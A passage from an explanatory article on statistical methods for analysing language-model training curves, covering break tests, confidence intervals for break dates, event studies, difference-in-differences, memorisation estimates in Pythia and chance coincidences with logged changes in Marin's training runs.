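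The search for the largest F is also poor at detecting a change near the end of a series, because it leaves out the last 15%. Hansen describes a later test by Andrews that covers this case. It measures how unusual the latest few errors are as a group, then does the same for every earlier group of that length. With 37 earlier checkpoints and 3 new ones, there are 35 earlier groups for comparison. If only one of them is as extreme as the latest, the p-value is 1/35, or about 3%. The test assumes that the earlier run is representative of normal variation, but not that the noise has a particular distribution.

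### How precise is the date?

The best single date is the one that leaves the smallest total squared error, which is also the date with the largest F. In the simple case of a change in an average with independent noise, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the date of

± 11 · σ² / d²

checkpoints, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d the size of the jump. In the example this is 11 × 4/2.25, or about 20 checkpoints either way, so the interval covers the entire run. Even if the team is sure that something changed, the data say almost nothing about when.

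Precision improves quickly with the size of the jump. A 3-point rise could be dated to within about 5 checkpoints either way, and a 6-point rise to within about 1. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the series, since checkpoints far from the break don't help to locate it. Saving checkpoints more often near the change does help, as long as their noise is reasonably independent.

Even these intervals tend to be too narrow when the break is small. An alternative by the economists Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller contains the true date about as often as it should, but can be very wide. Hansen applied both methods to the growth model. At 90% confidence, the standard interval ran from the second quarter of 1979 to the second quarter of 1982. The alternative ran from 1981 to 2011 and did not contain the best estimate, the last quarter of 1980. Hansen suggests calculating both. A large disagreement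 between them, as here, is a good reason not to put much weight on the date.

Software can also miscalculate confidence intervals. In *Validating multiple structural change models*, Zeileis and Kleiber used different software to reproduce most of Bai and Perron's results, but could not reproduce some of the confidence intervals, apparently because of numerical problems in the original program. A team that relies on a narrow interval should probably check it by simulation.

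### Why training curves strain these tests

Training curves bend even when nobody alters the run. For example, a score might rise with the logarithm of the step count, with no noise and no break, and be measured every 2,500 steps up to step 100,000. The largest F statistic is then about 88, ten times the threshold, and it places a break after step 25,000, where nothing happened. Rejecting "no break" in this case shows only that a flat line fits the scores badly.

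The date also depends on how the checkpoints are spaced. If the team instead takes 40 measurements of the same smooth curve, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from step 100 to step 100,000, the best break falls near step 3,000, because early training now makes up much more of the series. A break date that moves this far when the spacing changes is more likely to mark a bend than an abrupt change.

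Adding a slope to the regression helps if the curve is nearly straight. But Andrews's thresholds assume that the explanatory variables do not trend, and the step count does. It is safer to fit a smooth curve, simulate many runs by adding noise with the same size and correlation as the real noise, and repeat the whole search on each one. The largest F in the real run should be clearly higher than the largest F values from the simulated runs.

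Gradual improvements cause a related problem. Suppose the score in the 40-checkpoint example had risen steadily by 2 points between checkpoints 11 and 30. The averages of the two halves would still differ by 1.5 points, and F would be about 5.5, practically the same as for the sudden rise. To claim that a change was sudden, the team has to fit a gradual one as well. A convenient choice is the S-curve

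y = a + b / (1 + e^(−(t − c)/w))

where b is the size of the rise, c its midpoint and w its width. If the best w is much smaller than the gap between checkpoints, the data can't distinguish the rise from a jump. If w covers several checkpoints and the curve fits better than a jump, the change was gradual, and c is a midpoint and not the date of an event.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) can compare these fits. It increases with the squared error and with each extra parameter, so lower is better. In the example, the version n·ln(S/n) + p·ln(n), where S is the squared error and p is the number of parameters, gives 62.6 for no break and 60.8 for a break at a named date. If the team had to search for the date and counts it as an extra parameter, the break scores 64.5, which is worse than no break. This agrees with the F tests, although treating a date as one ordinary parameter is only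 a convention. An S-curve has four parameters, one more than the searched break, so it needs a smaller squared error to get a better score.

Learning-rate changes make the basic F statistic unreliable because they alter the noise, and the statistic uses one noise estimate for the whole series. Suppose a team lowers the learning rate after checkpoint 10, and the noise falls from 2 points to 1 for the remaining 30 checkpoints. A difference of 1.5 points between the averages then gives an F of 9.9, which passes even the threshold for a searched date. The pooled estimate comes mostly from the less noisy period, so it understates the noise in the first ten scores. Estimating the noise separately on each side gives an F of 5.2, which does not pass that threshold. A lower learning rate can also improve the score directly, so a team should expect both the level and the noise to change at that point.

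In some series, disturbances never fade. If a bad stretch of data sets a model back and training continues from the worse position, the measurements behave more like a random walk than like noise around a stable path. A random walk drifts for long periods, and ordinary tests easily mistake this drift for a break. Casini and Perron describe tests for a change of trend that work whether disturbances fade or persist, which makes them a better choice when a team doesn't know which kind of series it has.

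Finally, many runs have too few checkpoints for any of these tests. At Marin's spacing, 40 permanent checkpoints would take 800,000 steps, and the 15% rule would exclude the first and last 120,000. The training loss provides far more data because it has a value for every step. Its noise comes largely from differences between batches, so the noise can be nearly independent from step to step if the data is well shuffled. That assumption also fails in a run like Marin's, where related documents arrived together.

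### How researchers have dated changes in training

Published datings of training transitions mostly use simpler methods. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with three seeds. They wanted to know when some of its attention heads, the components that select which other words to use, began to focus on grammatically related words. They defined the break in a measurement f as the step t that maximises

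[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. This is the rise just after t minus the rise just before it, so the formula picks the sharpest upward bend. On a falling loss curve it would pick the corner where the drop levels off, and finding the start of the drop means reversing the sign.

Chen and colleagues found two breaks close together. First the attention heads suddenly became good at linking related words, and then the score on the grammar test BLiMP rose sharply. With every random seed, both happened during a steep fall in the loss between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000.

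The formula always returns a date, even for pure noise, and uses only three measurements. With independent noise of 2 points per checkpoint, its value varies with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so a 1.5-point jump like the one in the 40-checkpoint example would barely affect the date it picked. Chen and colleagues were dating much larger changes, which recurred at similar steps across seeds. They also found that the transitions remained when they used continuous scores, or replaced the step count with the overall size of the model's parameters. This other evidence makes their dates fairly convincing, even though the formula doesn't test for a break.

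Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, letter by letter, with five seeds. At each checkpoint they generated text, divided it into windows of 21 words, counted the correctly spelled words in each, and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which independent random events would produce. The mismatch, averaged over the seeds, rose sharply at steps 230 to 250, which they took as the transition.

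This range looks more precise than the evidence allows. Elsewhere the paper matches the same sharp rise to the checkpoint at step 350, and the growth in correctly spelled vocabulary sped up over steps 250 to 400. The paper also uses "step" and "epoch" interchangeably. The Poisson comparison tests whether correct words appear at random, not whether the training curve has a break. Hong and Hong read the date off the averaged curves, and their methods section has no comparison with a smooth curve. A smooth curve would have been a natural alternative to fit, because the average length of correct words rose in an S-shape, from about 1.5 letters to 2.5.

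In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) used two formal methods to date changes in grammar learning and got very different dates from the same data. They trained a model on 100 million words and tested it on all 67 of BLiMP's sentence types. For each type, they tracked how much higher the model's surprisal was on the ungrammatical sentences than on the grammatical ones. Their first method, which they call CUSUM, picks the date with the largest difference between the average before and the average after, so it is closer to a search for a single break than to the running total described above. The second method, from a software library called ruptures, compares whole distributions and applies a penalty for each break.

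For nine sentence types that the model got right only late in training, on average the first method dated the change to step 20,367 and the second to step 6,994. For one type of question, the first method dated it to step 350 and the second to step 9,750.

This is probably partly because the first method doesn't adjust for group size. In a series of 40 equally noisy checkpoints, the difference between averages is more than twice as noisy when one side has two checkpoints as when each has twenty. Noise therefore makes the method more likely to choose dates near the ends. In a list of 23 sentence types on which the model finished with the wrong preference, this method dated the change to step 350 or 1,250 for 15 of them, while ruptures dated all 23 between steps 3,450 and 9,750. The checkpoints were also much denser early on, when the model was changing fastest, and both methods use the order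 of the checkpoints but not the number of steps between them.

Manna and colleagues preferred the first method because it separated their groups of sentence types more clearly. But they defined those groups by the average preference in the first and last 30% of checkpoints. Dates calculated from the same preferences were likely to differ between the groups even if the dates were wrong, so the clearer separation is weak evidence that the method dates changes correctly.

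Of these methods for training curves, only ruptures can return "no change", but its chance of a false alarm depends on the penalty, and it gives no p-value. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi, 2026) comes closer to good practice. It studies active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people should label next. The paper fits connected straight lines to several measurements and uses BIC to choose the number of bends. It accepts a transition only if at least two measurements have a statistically significant change of slope near the same point and a different factor becomes the main limit on learning. The horizontal axis is the number of labelled examples, but the procedure would work with training steps. The slope tests would still need the higher thresholds, because the dates being tested are found by search.

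### From a date to a list of suspects

A precise date can rule out many possible causes. If the interval extends five checkpoints either side of the estimated date, an alteration made after the interval ends can't have started the change, and one made long before it is plausible only if something explains the delay. The alterations inside the interval are the main candidates, but any of them could be there by chance, and the real cause may not be among them. The seed fault in SmolLM3, for example, had no date for a break test to match.

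Even a precise date can't separate the effects of changes made together, such as those Marin made at around 2.7 trillion tokens. The order of two breaks can suggest that one caused the other, but can't establish it. Chen and colleagues had evidence that the attention pattern came before the grammatical skill, but they had to suppress the pattern during training to find out whether the skill depended on it.

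## Testing a suspected cause with an event study

A break test can show that a score changed at about the time of an alteration, but not how much the alteration contributed. An event study estimates that contribution by taking the path the score actually followed and subtracting the path expected without the alteration.

### How the method works in finance

The method comes from research on share prices. In 1969 the economists Eugene Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll used it to study stock splits, in which a company replaces each share with several cheaper ones. Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to any one company, so the economists first had to estimate how each share would have moved without the split.

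The usual estimate relies on the share's past relationship with the whole market. Using only days before the event, the researcher fits

R_t = α + β · M_t + ε_t

where R_t is the share's return (its percentage gain) on day t, M_t is the market's return, α is the share's average return when the market is flat, β is how strongly the share moves with the market, and ε_t is whatever remains. The abnormal return on a day after the event is then

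AR_t = R_t − (α + β · M_t)

with α and β kept at their earlier values. If α is zero, β is 1.5 and the market rises by 2%, the share should rise by 3%. If it rises by 5%, the abnormal return is 2%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative effect.

Craig MacKinlay's 1997 survey of event studies covers several other ways to estimate the expected return. The choice of method can determine the result. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu show this in *Causal inference in Financial Event Studies*, using the November 2008 leak that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary. An earlier study had found a large rise in the shares of firms connected to Geithner. They compared those firms with a synthetic control, an average of other firms weighted to match the connected firms' returns before the leak. The estimated effect shrank considerably, and it was practically zero when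 they drew the controls from all firms instead of only banks.

The connected firms normally responded to the market differently from the firms in the original comparison, and the leak came during days of extreme market movements. A similar error can occur in training if a team adds code data just as the learning rate begins to decay. Suppose the lower learning rate raises the control scores by 2 points, and coding scores have always responded 1.5 times as strongly. Coding scores would then rise by 3 points without the new data, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the extra point to the data.

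Such errors can cancel out across many events. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu also looked at companies joining the S&P 500 share index between 1976 and 2020. The different methods gave similar answers for the day of the announcement because the announcement dates were unrelated to market movements. A team that changes its data mixture once has only one date, so its case is much closer to the Geithner study.

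The length of the window also matters. An error of 0.02 percentage points a day is too small to notice on the day of an announcement, but it adds up to 5 points over 250 trading days.

### Predicting the path of a training run

The simplest expected path for a training run comes from its own past. Suppose a team adds code data at step 100,000, when the loss on held-out text is 2.500. Until then the loss has been falling as a power of the step count, with the exponent of 0.034 that Mircea and colleagues found for OLMo-1B. Without the new data, the loss at step 110,000 should be

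2.500 × (100,000 / 110,000)^0.034 ≈ 2.492

If the team measures 2.480, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.012. But if the true exponent were 0.044, the expected loss would be 0.0024 lower and the estimated effect a fifth smaller. By step 200,000, the same error in the exponent would shift the expected loss by 0.017, which is more than the whole estimated effect. It is therefore much safer to measure an event's effect soon after the event, provided the effect has had time to appear.

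A team that extrapolates after the fact can also choose, even unintentionally, the curve that gives the answer it expected. Publishing a forecast before the run starts prevents this. Marin does so for its big runs, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). Its Delphi models were trained with one recipe at increasing scales. The team fitted a formula relating loss to computing power on the smaller models and used it to predict the final loss of the largest, which had 25 billion parameters. The forecast was within 0.2% and used 300 times less computing power than the run, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description Marin published with one of the smaller models.

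Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) reports that Marin's next large model, with 129 billion parameters, achieved a lower loss than the forecast 2.252. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) puts the difference at under 1%.

A forecast accurate to within 1% is impressive, but it is too coarse for many event studies. It would reveal a badly broken run but miss the effects of many ordinary changes to the data. One per cent of 2.252 is 0.023, nearly twice the effect of the code data in the example above. At OLMo-1B's rate of improvement, a model would need about a third more training to lower its loss by 1%. Even an error of 0.2% is equivalent to about 6% more training.

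It also predicts only the end of the run, while an event study needs an expected value at each checkpoint. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) describes how to get these values by fine-tuning a small language model on the public logs of earlier training runs to predict a new run's whole loss curve from its settings.

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* stays closer to the finance method. It fits a curve to the first part of a run's loss on mathematics text, predicts the final loss, and records the error. Each of the completed runs it uses has a single data mixture and a single learning-rate setting, so the errors indicate roughly how far such a forecast misses when neither changes. An event's estimated effect should be clearly larger than these errors.

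To forecast exam scores, Marin first predicts a continuous measure, such as the probability of the right answer, and then converts it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. A coding score could therefore differ from its forecast because the conversion is wrong for this model, even if the predicted probabilities were right.

A forecast also has to leave out the event under study. In August 2026, Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters after publishing a forecast of the model's performance on Paloma, a standard collection of held-out text. The forecast was based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), from the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, describes the forecast as a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the run during training.

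The run had two changes of data mixture, two increases in the length of the training texts and one change in how the processors exchanged data before pre-training ended on 5 November. Dial marks all of these on the loss curve. If the finished model beats its forecast, we can't tell from the forecast alone how much of the gain came from each change.

Training loss is a poor outcome for studying a change in the data mixture. Dial notes that code is easier to predict, so an earlier Marin model, Snowball, had a lower training loss than it would have had with less code in its mixture. Adding code can lower the training loss at once, before the model has learned anything from it. Loss on held-out text avoids this problem.

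### Comparing with a control series

A team can measure a control series that the event should not have affected, instead of predicting how the treated series would have changed without the event. It then subtracts the change in the control series from the change in the treated series. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between the two series and any improvement they share.

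When there are many series and many checkpoints, a regression does the same job:

Y_it = η_i + θ_t + Σ_k δ_k · D_it^k + v_it

Y_it is the score of unit i at checkpoint t, where a unit is anything the team measures repeatedly, such as a run or a skill. The unit effect η_i is a constant for each unit and allows for some skills always scoring higher than others. The time effect θ_t is a constant for each checkpoint and captures improvement common to all units.

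The number k counts checkpoints from the last one before the event, so it is negative earlier in the run. D_it^k equals 1 if unit i is treated and checkpoint t is at position k, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient δ_k is the treated units' change from k = 0 minus the controls' change. The sum leaves out k = 0 because that checkpoint is the baseline. The last term, v_it, is noise.

*Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (Callaway, 2022) starts from a simpler version with one coefficient for the whole period after the event. Separate coefficients for each period are more informative, because those after the event show whether the effect came at once, grew or faded, and those before it show whether the treated and control units were already moving apart.

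What can serve as a unit depends on what the team has:

| Unit | Treated | Control | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | The altered run | A similar run without the alteration | Cost, and differences between the runs |
| Seeds | Several altered runs | Several unaltered runs | Even higher cost |
| Skills | The skill the event should affect | Other skills of the same model | All skills share the same parameters |
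| Batches | Text the model has trained on | Text it has not trained on | Answers a narrower question |

The best control is an unaltered run restarted from the same checkpoint, if a team has the resources for one. Marin had a control run when it tested whether to add reformatted text from Wikipedia, arXiv or Stack Exchange during the decay phase. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists no major improvement over the control for any of the three sources. Lowering the learning rate, as happens in the decay phase, usually reduces the loss by itself, so comparing scores before and after the phase could easily have made all three look useful.

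### What has to be true

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the event, the treated and control units would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. No data can confirm this assumption for the period after the event, because nobody observes the treated unit without the event.

Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20% on coding questions and 60% on history questions, and both rise by 10 points. The trends are parallel in percentage points, but coding loss falls from 1.61 to 1.20 while history loss falls only from 0.51 to 0.36. A team using loss would find an "effect" on coding of about 0.25, and a team using probabilities would find none. Callaway notes that parallel trends usually require unit and time effects to be additive, which economic theory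 often gives no reason to expect. There is no obvious reason to expect it in training either, so a result that holds on both scales deserves much more confidence.

The method also assumes no anticipation, meaning that the event has no effect before its date. This assumption can fail on stock markets, where people trade on rumours. It is safer in training, since a gradient step can't depend on data that the model hasn't yet received. But the date in the log may be wrong. Marin's change to keep out the leaked test questions, for example, did not take effect when the team made it. Smoothing the scores can also make part of the effect appear before the event, if each point on the curve averages the checkpoints on both sides of it.

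The no-spillover assumption, that the event does not affect the controls, is the one that fails most often when comparing skills within one model. Every skill uses the same parameters, and a training step on code can change all of them. If learning code also improves the model's mathematics, a mathematics score used as a control will rise with the coding score, and the comparison will understate the effect of the code.

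The opposite error is just as easy to make, because the proportions in a data mixture add up to 100%. Raising code from 10% to 20% cuts everything else from 90% to 80%. If the team reduces every other kind of text by the same proportion, the model sees 11% less of each. A history score might improve more slowly as a result, and this would be part of the reason the gap between coding and history widened.

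A change in the learning rate or a software fault may affect every skill. Comparing skills can still show relative effects, such as whether new code data changed coding more than it changed other skills, but it doesn't give the total effect of the data on coding.

### When the gap was already growing

Suppose a team increases the share of code in its training data and tracks a coding score and a control score. The table gives each score relative to its value at the last checkpoint before the increase.

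| Checkpoint relative to the baseline | Coding score | Control score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +5 | +4.0 | +2.5 | +1.5 |

Simple difference-in-differences gives an effect of 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 points. But the gap had already grown by 1.0 point over the five checkpoints before the increase, or 0.2 per checkpoint. If that pre-trend had continued, it would have added another 1.0 by checkpoint +5, leaving only 0.5 points to attribute to the new data.

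Removing the pre-trend means assuming that the gap would have kept growing in a straight line, instead of assuming parallel trends. The econometricians Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth developed a sensitivity analysis for this situation. As Callaway describes it, the analysis calculates how far the trends would have to depart from parallel for the conclusion to fail, and compares that with the departures observed before the event.

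One version assumes that, without the event, the gap would have changed no faster than the fastest growth seen earlier. Here that limit is 0.2 points per checkpoint in either direction, so drift could have contributed between −1.0 and +1.0 points to the measured 1.5. The effect of the code is then between 0.5 and 2.5 points. If the team allows drift 1.5 times as fast, the range becomes 0 to 3.0 points, and the team can no longer rule out that the code had no effect.

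A stricter version assumes that the old trend continued but allows its slope to change a little at each checkpoint. If the slope rose by just 0.033 points at every checkpoint, the gap would grow by 0.23, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, which adds up to 1.5. Learning curves usually bend, and a bend this slight would be enough to explain the entire result.

These ranges also leave out noise. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points from one checkpoint to the next, the simple estimate of 1.5 has a standard error of 1.0, because it combines four noisy scores. Estimating the pre-trend from the six checkpoints up to the baseline and removing it raises the standard error to about 1.6, so an estimate of 0.5 is no evidence of an effect.

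Many researchers test whether the gap had a significant trend before the event and proceed as normal if it didn't. Roth showed in 2022 that passing such a test is weak evidence that there was no trend. In the example, an estimate of the slope of 0.2 from six checkpoints would have a standard error of 0.17. A test at the 5% level would detect the trend only about one time in five, even though the trend accounts for two thirds of the apparent effect.

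The remaining error can even be larger among runs that pass the test. A growing gap is more likely to look flat when noise makes it too small at the last checkpoint before the event. That checkpoint is the baseline, so the gap at every later checkpoint looks larger in comparison. In this example, the false part of the gain averages about 1.16 points among runs that pass, instead of 1.0. It is better to report the pre-event coefficients and the sensitivity analysis than only that a test found nothing.

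### How much noise, when there is only one event

A single treated run provides little basis for a standard error, though regression software will usually print one. Measuring 20 skills at 40 checkpoints gives 800 scores, and the error will look small if the software treats them as independent, even though there has been only one event. If an odd stretch of documents arrived at the same time as the new mixture, it could have moved many of the scores together, and measuring more skills wouldn't help to separate its effect from the mixture's.

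The standard error in the coding example has the same weakness. It accounts for the jitter from one checkpoint to the next, but not for the larger disturbances that occasionally affect a run and last for a while.

Placebo dates give some idea of how large those disturbances are. The team pretends that the event happened at an earlier checkpoint, when nothing changed, and calculates the effect in the same way. Suppose the real event came just after checkpoint 30, and the estimate compares a baseline score with the score five checkpoints later. Checkpoints 1 to 25 can then each serve as a placebo baseline. If the real estimate is larger than all 25 placebo estimates, it ranks first out of 26, which gives a p-value of about 4%.

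That figure overstates the evidence because the placebo windows overlap. Only five non-overlapping windows fit into those 30 checkpoints. Adding the window being tested makes six, and ranking first out of six gives a p-value of about 17%. Early checkpoints may also be a bad guide to later ones, since models improve faster and scores often vary more near the start of training. If the team chose the date in response to the scores, other dates are not a fair comparison.

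A permutation test uses other runs instead of other dates. The team treats each control run in turn as if it were the altered one, calculates an effect for it, and ranks the real estimate among the results. A p-value of 5% requires 19 control runs, with the altered run ranking first out of the 20. With three control runs, about as many as most teams can afford, the p-value can't be below 25%.

Using skills as the units takes much less compute but is less reliable. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments, some groups of grammar questions were several times noisier than others, and the noisiest would often rank first by chance. Dividing each skill's estimate by its normal variation before the event reduces this problem, but the skills still rise and fall together because they share parameters.

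### Events at different dates

In some studies, the event reaches several treated units at different times. For example, a team might introduce the same data early in one run and later in another. Pooling the runs in a regression with a single coefficient for "has had the data" can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose the scores of two runs, A and B, would not change without the new data. Run A gets the data after checkpoint 1 and run B after checkpoint 2. In each run, the data raise the score by 1 point at the next checkpoint and by 2 points at the one after that.

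| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Run B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The regression averages two comparisons and estimates an effect of 0.5 points, although the real effect is never less than 1. Between checkpoints 1 and 2, run A rises by 1 point and the untreated run B stays level, which correctly gives 1. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, run B rises by 1 point, but so does run A, because the data's effect on run A is still growing. Using run A as the control therefore gives an estimated effect of 0 for run B.

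If run A's score had reached 4 at checkpoint 3, the regression would give −0.5, and data that helped both runs would appear harmful. Callaway reports that economists sometimes call comparisons with an already treated control "forbidden comparisons". Using a separate coefficient for each checkpoint doesn't fully solve the problem if the effect differs between groups treated early and groups treated late.

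Several newer methods avoid it by never using an already treated unit as a control. The one by Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna groups units by when they were treated, estimates each group's effect separately at each later date, and then averages the results. For the two runs above, it would give an estimated effect of 1 for run A at checkpoint 2 and no estimate for checkpoint 3, because by then no untreated run is left. To measure lasting effects, a team therefore needs at least one run that never gets the data.

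### Measuring memorisation

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) applied this method to language-model training to estimate how much better a model predicts a text because it has trained on that text. Training many models with and without the text is expensive and gives the average effect across similar runs, rather than the effect on one particular model.

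They noticed that an ordinary training run already has the structure of an event study. Each batch enters training at a known step, and the validation text never enters at all. For a batch used at step g, the estimated memorisation at a later checkpoint c is

τ(g, c) = [Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞)]

where Y_c(g) is the average log-likelihood at checkpoint c of the texts in the batch, that is, the logarithm of the probability the model gives them. The symbol ∞ marks validation texts, and g − 1 is the checkpoint before the model trains on the batch. If the log-likelihood of the batch rises by 8 and that of the validation texts by 5, the estimate is 3.

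Comparing the two groups after training would work if they were random samples from the same collection. But developers often remove duplicates from the training data and not from the validation data, which can make one group easier to predict. Difference-in-differences needs only the two groups' trends to match. It is also better than the common method of checking whether the model can recite a text from its opening words, which assumes the model could not do so without training on that text. That assumption is reasonable for a long and unusual passage, but much less so for a short or predictable one.

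Lesci and colleagues used Pythia, a set of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The versions they chose were trained on 207 billion tokens of English text with duplicates removed, and the study covers the first pass through that text, up to step 95,000. Pythia has a public checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so they treated all the batches between consecutive checkpoints as one group. They sampled 100 texts from each group and 2,000 validation texts, and calculated the log-likelihood of each text at 96 checkpoints.

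This produces about 4,560 estimates for each model. With ordinary 5% tests, around 230 would be significant by chance. Lesci and colleagues therefore widened the confidence intervals to cover all the estimates at once.

The model showed some memorisation of every group of batches at the first checkpoint after training on it, and this effect was stronger early in training. By the end of the first pass, many groups had no significant memorisation left, and the model remembered the most recent groups best. On average, the memorisation that survived stopped declining about 25,000 steps after the model trained on the text. Larger models memorised more and kept it for longer, while the smallest kept nothing measurable. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the 410-million-parameter model. Lesci and colleagues suggest that developers who don't want a model to memorise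 a text they use should put it early in training.

Lesci and colleagues conclude that data order and the learning rate determine memorisation. Their conclusion about the learning rate is less secure. It seems plausible that a model trained at a high learning rate stores new text strongly and then overwrites it quickly, and early memorisation did follow the learning-rate curve. But in all the Pythia models, the learning rate fell steadily after a short warm-up. Later batches were therefore used when the learning rate was lower and the model was more developed, so the effects of the two can't be separated with these data. An earlier study by Pythia's developers found no effect of a text's position on memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because they used different measures and statistics.

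The method's stated assumptions are parallel trends and no anticipation. Spillover is clearly present too, since training on a batch also helps the model predict validation texts. This is mostly harmless when measuring memorisation. If one text had been left out of a batch, another would have taken its place and taught the model about as much English. Subtracting the improvement on validation texts removes that general learning and leaves the extra benefit of having seen those exact words.

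Near-copies are more of a problem. If a validation text closely resembles one in the batch, training on the batch also improves the model's predictions on the validation text, and the estimate is too low. If a near-copy appears later in the training data, it reinforces the model's memorisation of the original, which then seems to last longer than it otherwise would. Removing duplicates from the training data, as the developers of these Pythia versions did, reduces the second error.

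For a mixture change, general learning is a large part of what the team wants to measure, so subtracting it would remove much of the effect. Lesci and colleagues also had thousands of texts randomly shuffled across different training dates, as well as texts that never entered training. A mixture change, by contrast, usually happens on one date and affects the whole model.

Later in the training of Marin's 8-billion-parameter model, the learning rate and the data mixture changed together three times. At 3.78 trillion tokens, Marin lowered the learning rate and added higher-quality data. At 4.78 trillion, it raised the learning rate again and moved to a different selection of web text. At 11.1 trillion, it began decaying the learning rate again and added several new datasets. An event study of this run could therefore at best estimate the joint effect of the learning rate and the mixture.

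## Why a change and an event can coincide without a causal link

An event study starts from a suspected event. An investigator often finds that event by searching the log for something that happened close to the jump. The log of a long run will often contain a nearby event that had nothing to do with the jump.

### Chance matches

Suppose a log lists 20 alterations, and the investigator counts an alteration as a match if it came within 1% of the run's length on either side of the jump. That window covers 2% of the run, so an alteration made at a random time misses it with probability 0.98. If the 20 dates are independent, they all miss with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. The chance of at least one match is therefore

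1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 0.33

*Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) derives the same formula for chance matches between two series of events, such as floods and epidemics.

If a behaviour change would coincide with an alteration by chance a third of the time, finding that the two coincide is weak evidence that the alteration was responsible. It can at most triple the odds, even if a real cause would always produce such a match.

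The 33% figure depends on the dates being independent, but teams tend to make changes in clusters. If all 20 came at the same step, their windows would cover only 2% of the run. If they were evenly spread, the windows would cover 40%. With a real log, the investigator can measure the share of the run that the windows cover, which is the chance that a randomly timed jump would land in one. This still assumes that a jump was equally likely at any point, although models usually change faster early in training.

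A cause can't come after its effect, so if the date of the jump is exact, only earlier alterations count and the chance of a coincidence falls to 18%. Test scores rarely give an exact date. When dates are uncertain, Donges and colleagues suggest looking for alterations in a window on both sides of the jump.

Checking more metrics or using a wider window makes a chance match much more likely. Suppose the windows cover a third of the run and each metric jumps once, at an unrelated time. The chance that at least one jump falls in a window is 70% for three metrics and 87% for five, though less if the metrics move together. With one metric and 20 alterations, widening the window from 1% to 3% of the run on each side raises the chance of a match to 71%.

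Counting only major changes lowers the chance of a match, to 8% if there are four of them, but that figure is valid only if the investigator decided which changes were major before seeing the jump. Physicists have a similar problem with gravitational-wave detectors, which record more than 200,000 channels of data on the instruments and their surroundings. In *A Coincidence Null-Test for Poisson-Distributed Events*, Essick, Mo and Katsavounidis (2020) try several thresholds for how strong a disturbance must be to count, and keep the one that makes the coincidence look most significant. To correct for that choice, they run the same search at random times and see how often it finds an equally strong coincidence. An investigator could run the same check on a training log in a few minutes.

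At about step 72,200 of Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, the team added a filter to limit unusually large updates, then accidentally switched it off from roughly step 74,000 to step 80,000. The run became much less stable around then, and the team thinks the lapse may have contributed, but this is hard to judge. The filter was off for about 7.5% of the first 80,000 steps, so a randomly timed deterioration would have coincided with the lapse about one time in 13. But the team also changed the hardware, the batch size and the limits on gradients during those steps, and a deterioration that coincided with any of these changes would have looked suspicious too. The run had also been spiking well before the lapse, which was why the team added the filter.

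The remedy is to name the event, the metric and the window before looking at the results. With one of each, and a window of 1% on either side, the chance of an accidental match is 2%. Marin follows a similar practice, which it treats as preregistration: before an experiment, contributors write down what they will change, which metrics they will use and what they expect to happen. For a change during a run, they would also need to say how soon the effect should appear.

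Nobody can specify an accidental fault before it happens, but repeated matches between faults and behaviour changes can help show whether the two are linked. Suppose a run has five loss spikes, and four of them occur close to a restart. If the windows around the restarts cover a third of the run, at least four of the five spikes would fall inside them by chance about 4.5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the spikes are independent and far apart compared with the window.

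### Several changes at once

At around 2.7 trillion tokens, Marin changed the hardware, batch size, learning rate, schedule and position settings of its 8-billion-parameter model. A brief spike followed, which the team attributed to the position settings. The model represents word positions by rotating the vectors that its attention heads compare. Marin had been using the rotation settings of Meta's Llama 2 by mistake, and switched to those of Llama 3. This could plausibly have caused the spike, because the angles changed at once while the parameters were still adapted to the old ones.

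The learning rate is also a plausible cause. Marin raised it by 70% without a new warm-up, which in AdamW makes each step 70% longer if nothing else changes. The schedule is a third possibility. The old schedule repeatedly lowered and raised the learning rate, and the loss normally rises when the rate does. If the switch came just after a low point, the loss would have risen anyway.

A later transition in the same run provides a little evidence that a large increase in the learning rate doesn't have to cause serious trouble. At 4.78 trillion tokens, the team raised the rate tenfold while moving to a new data mixture, and expected a large spike in the loss. The loss jumped but then settled slightly below its level before the previous decay phase. But this time the team spread the increase over 2,000 steps, and the new mixture could have lowered the loss while the higher learning rate raised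 it.

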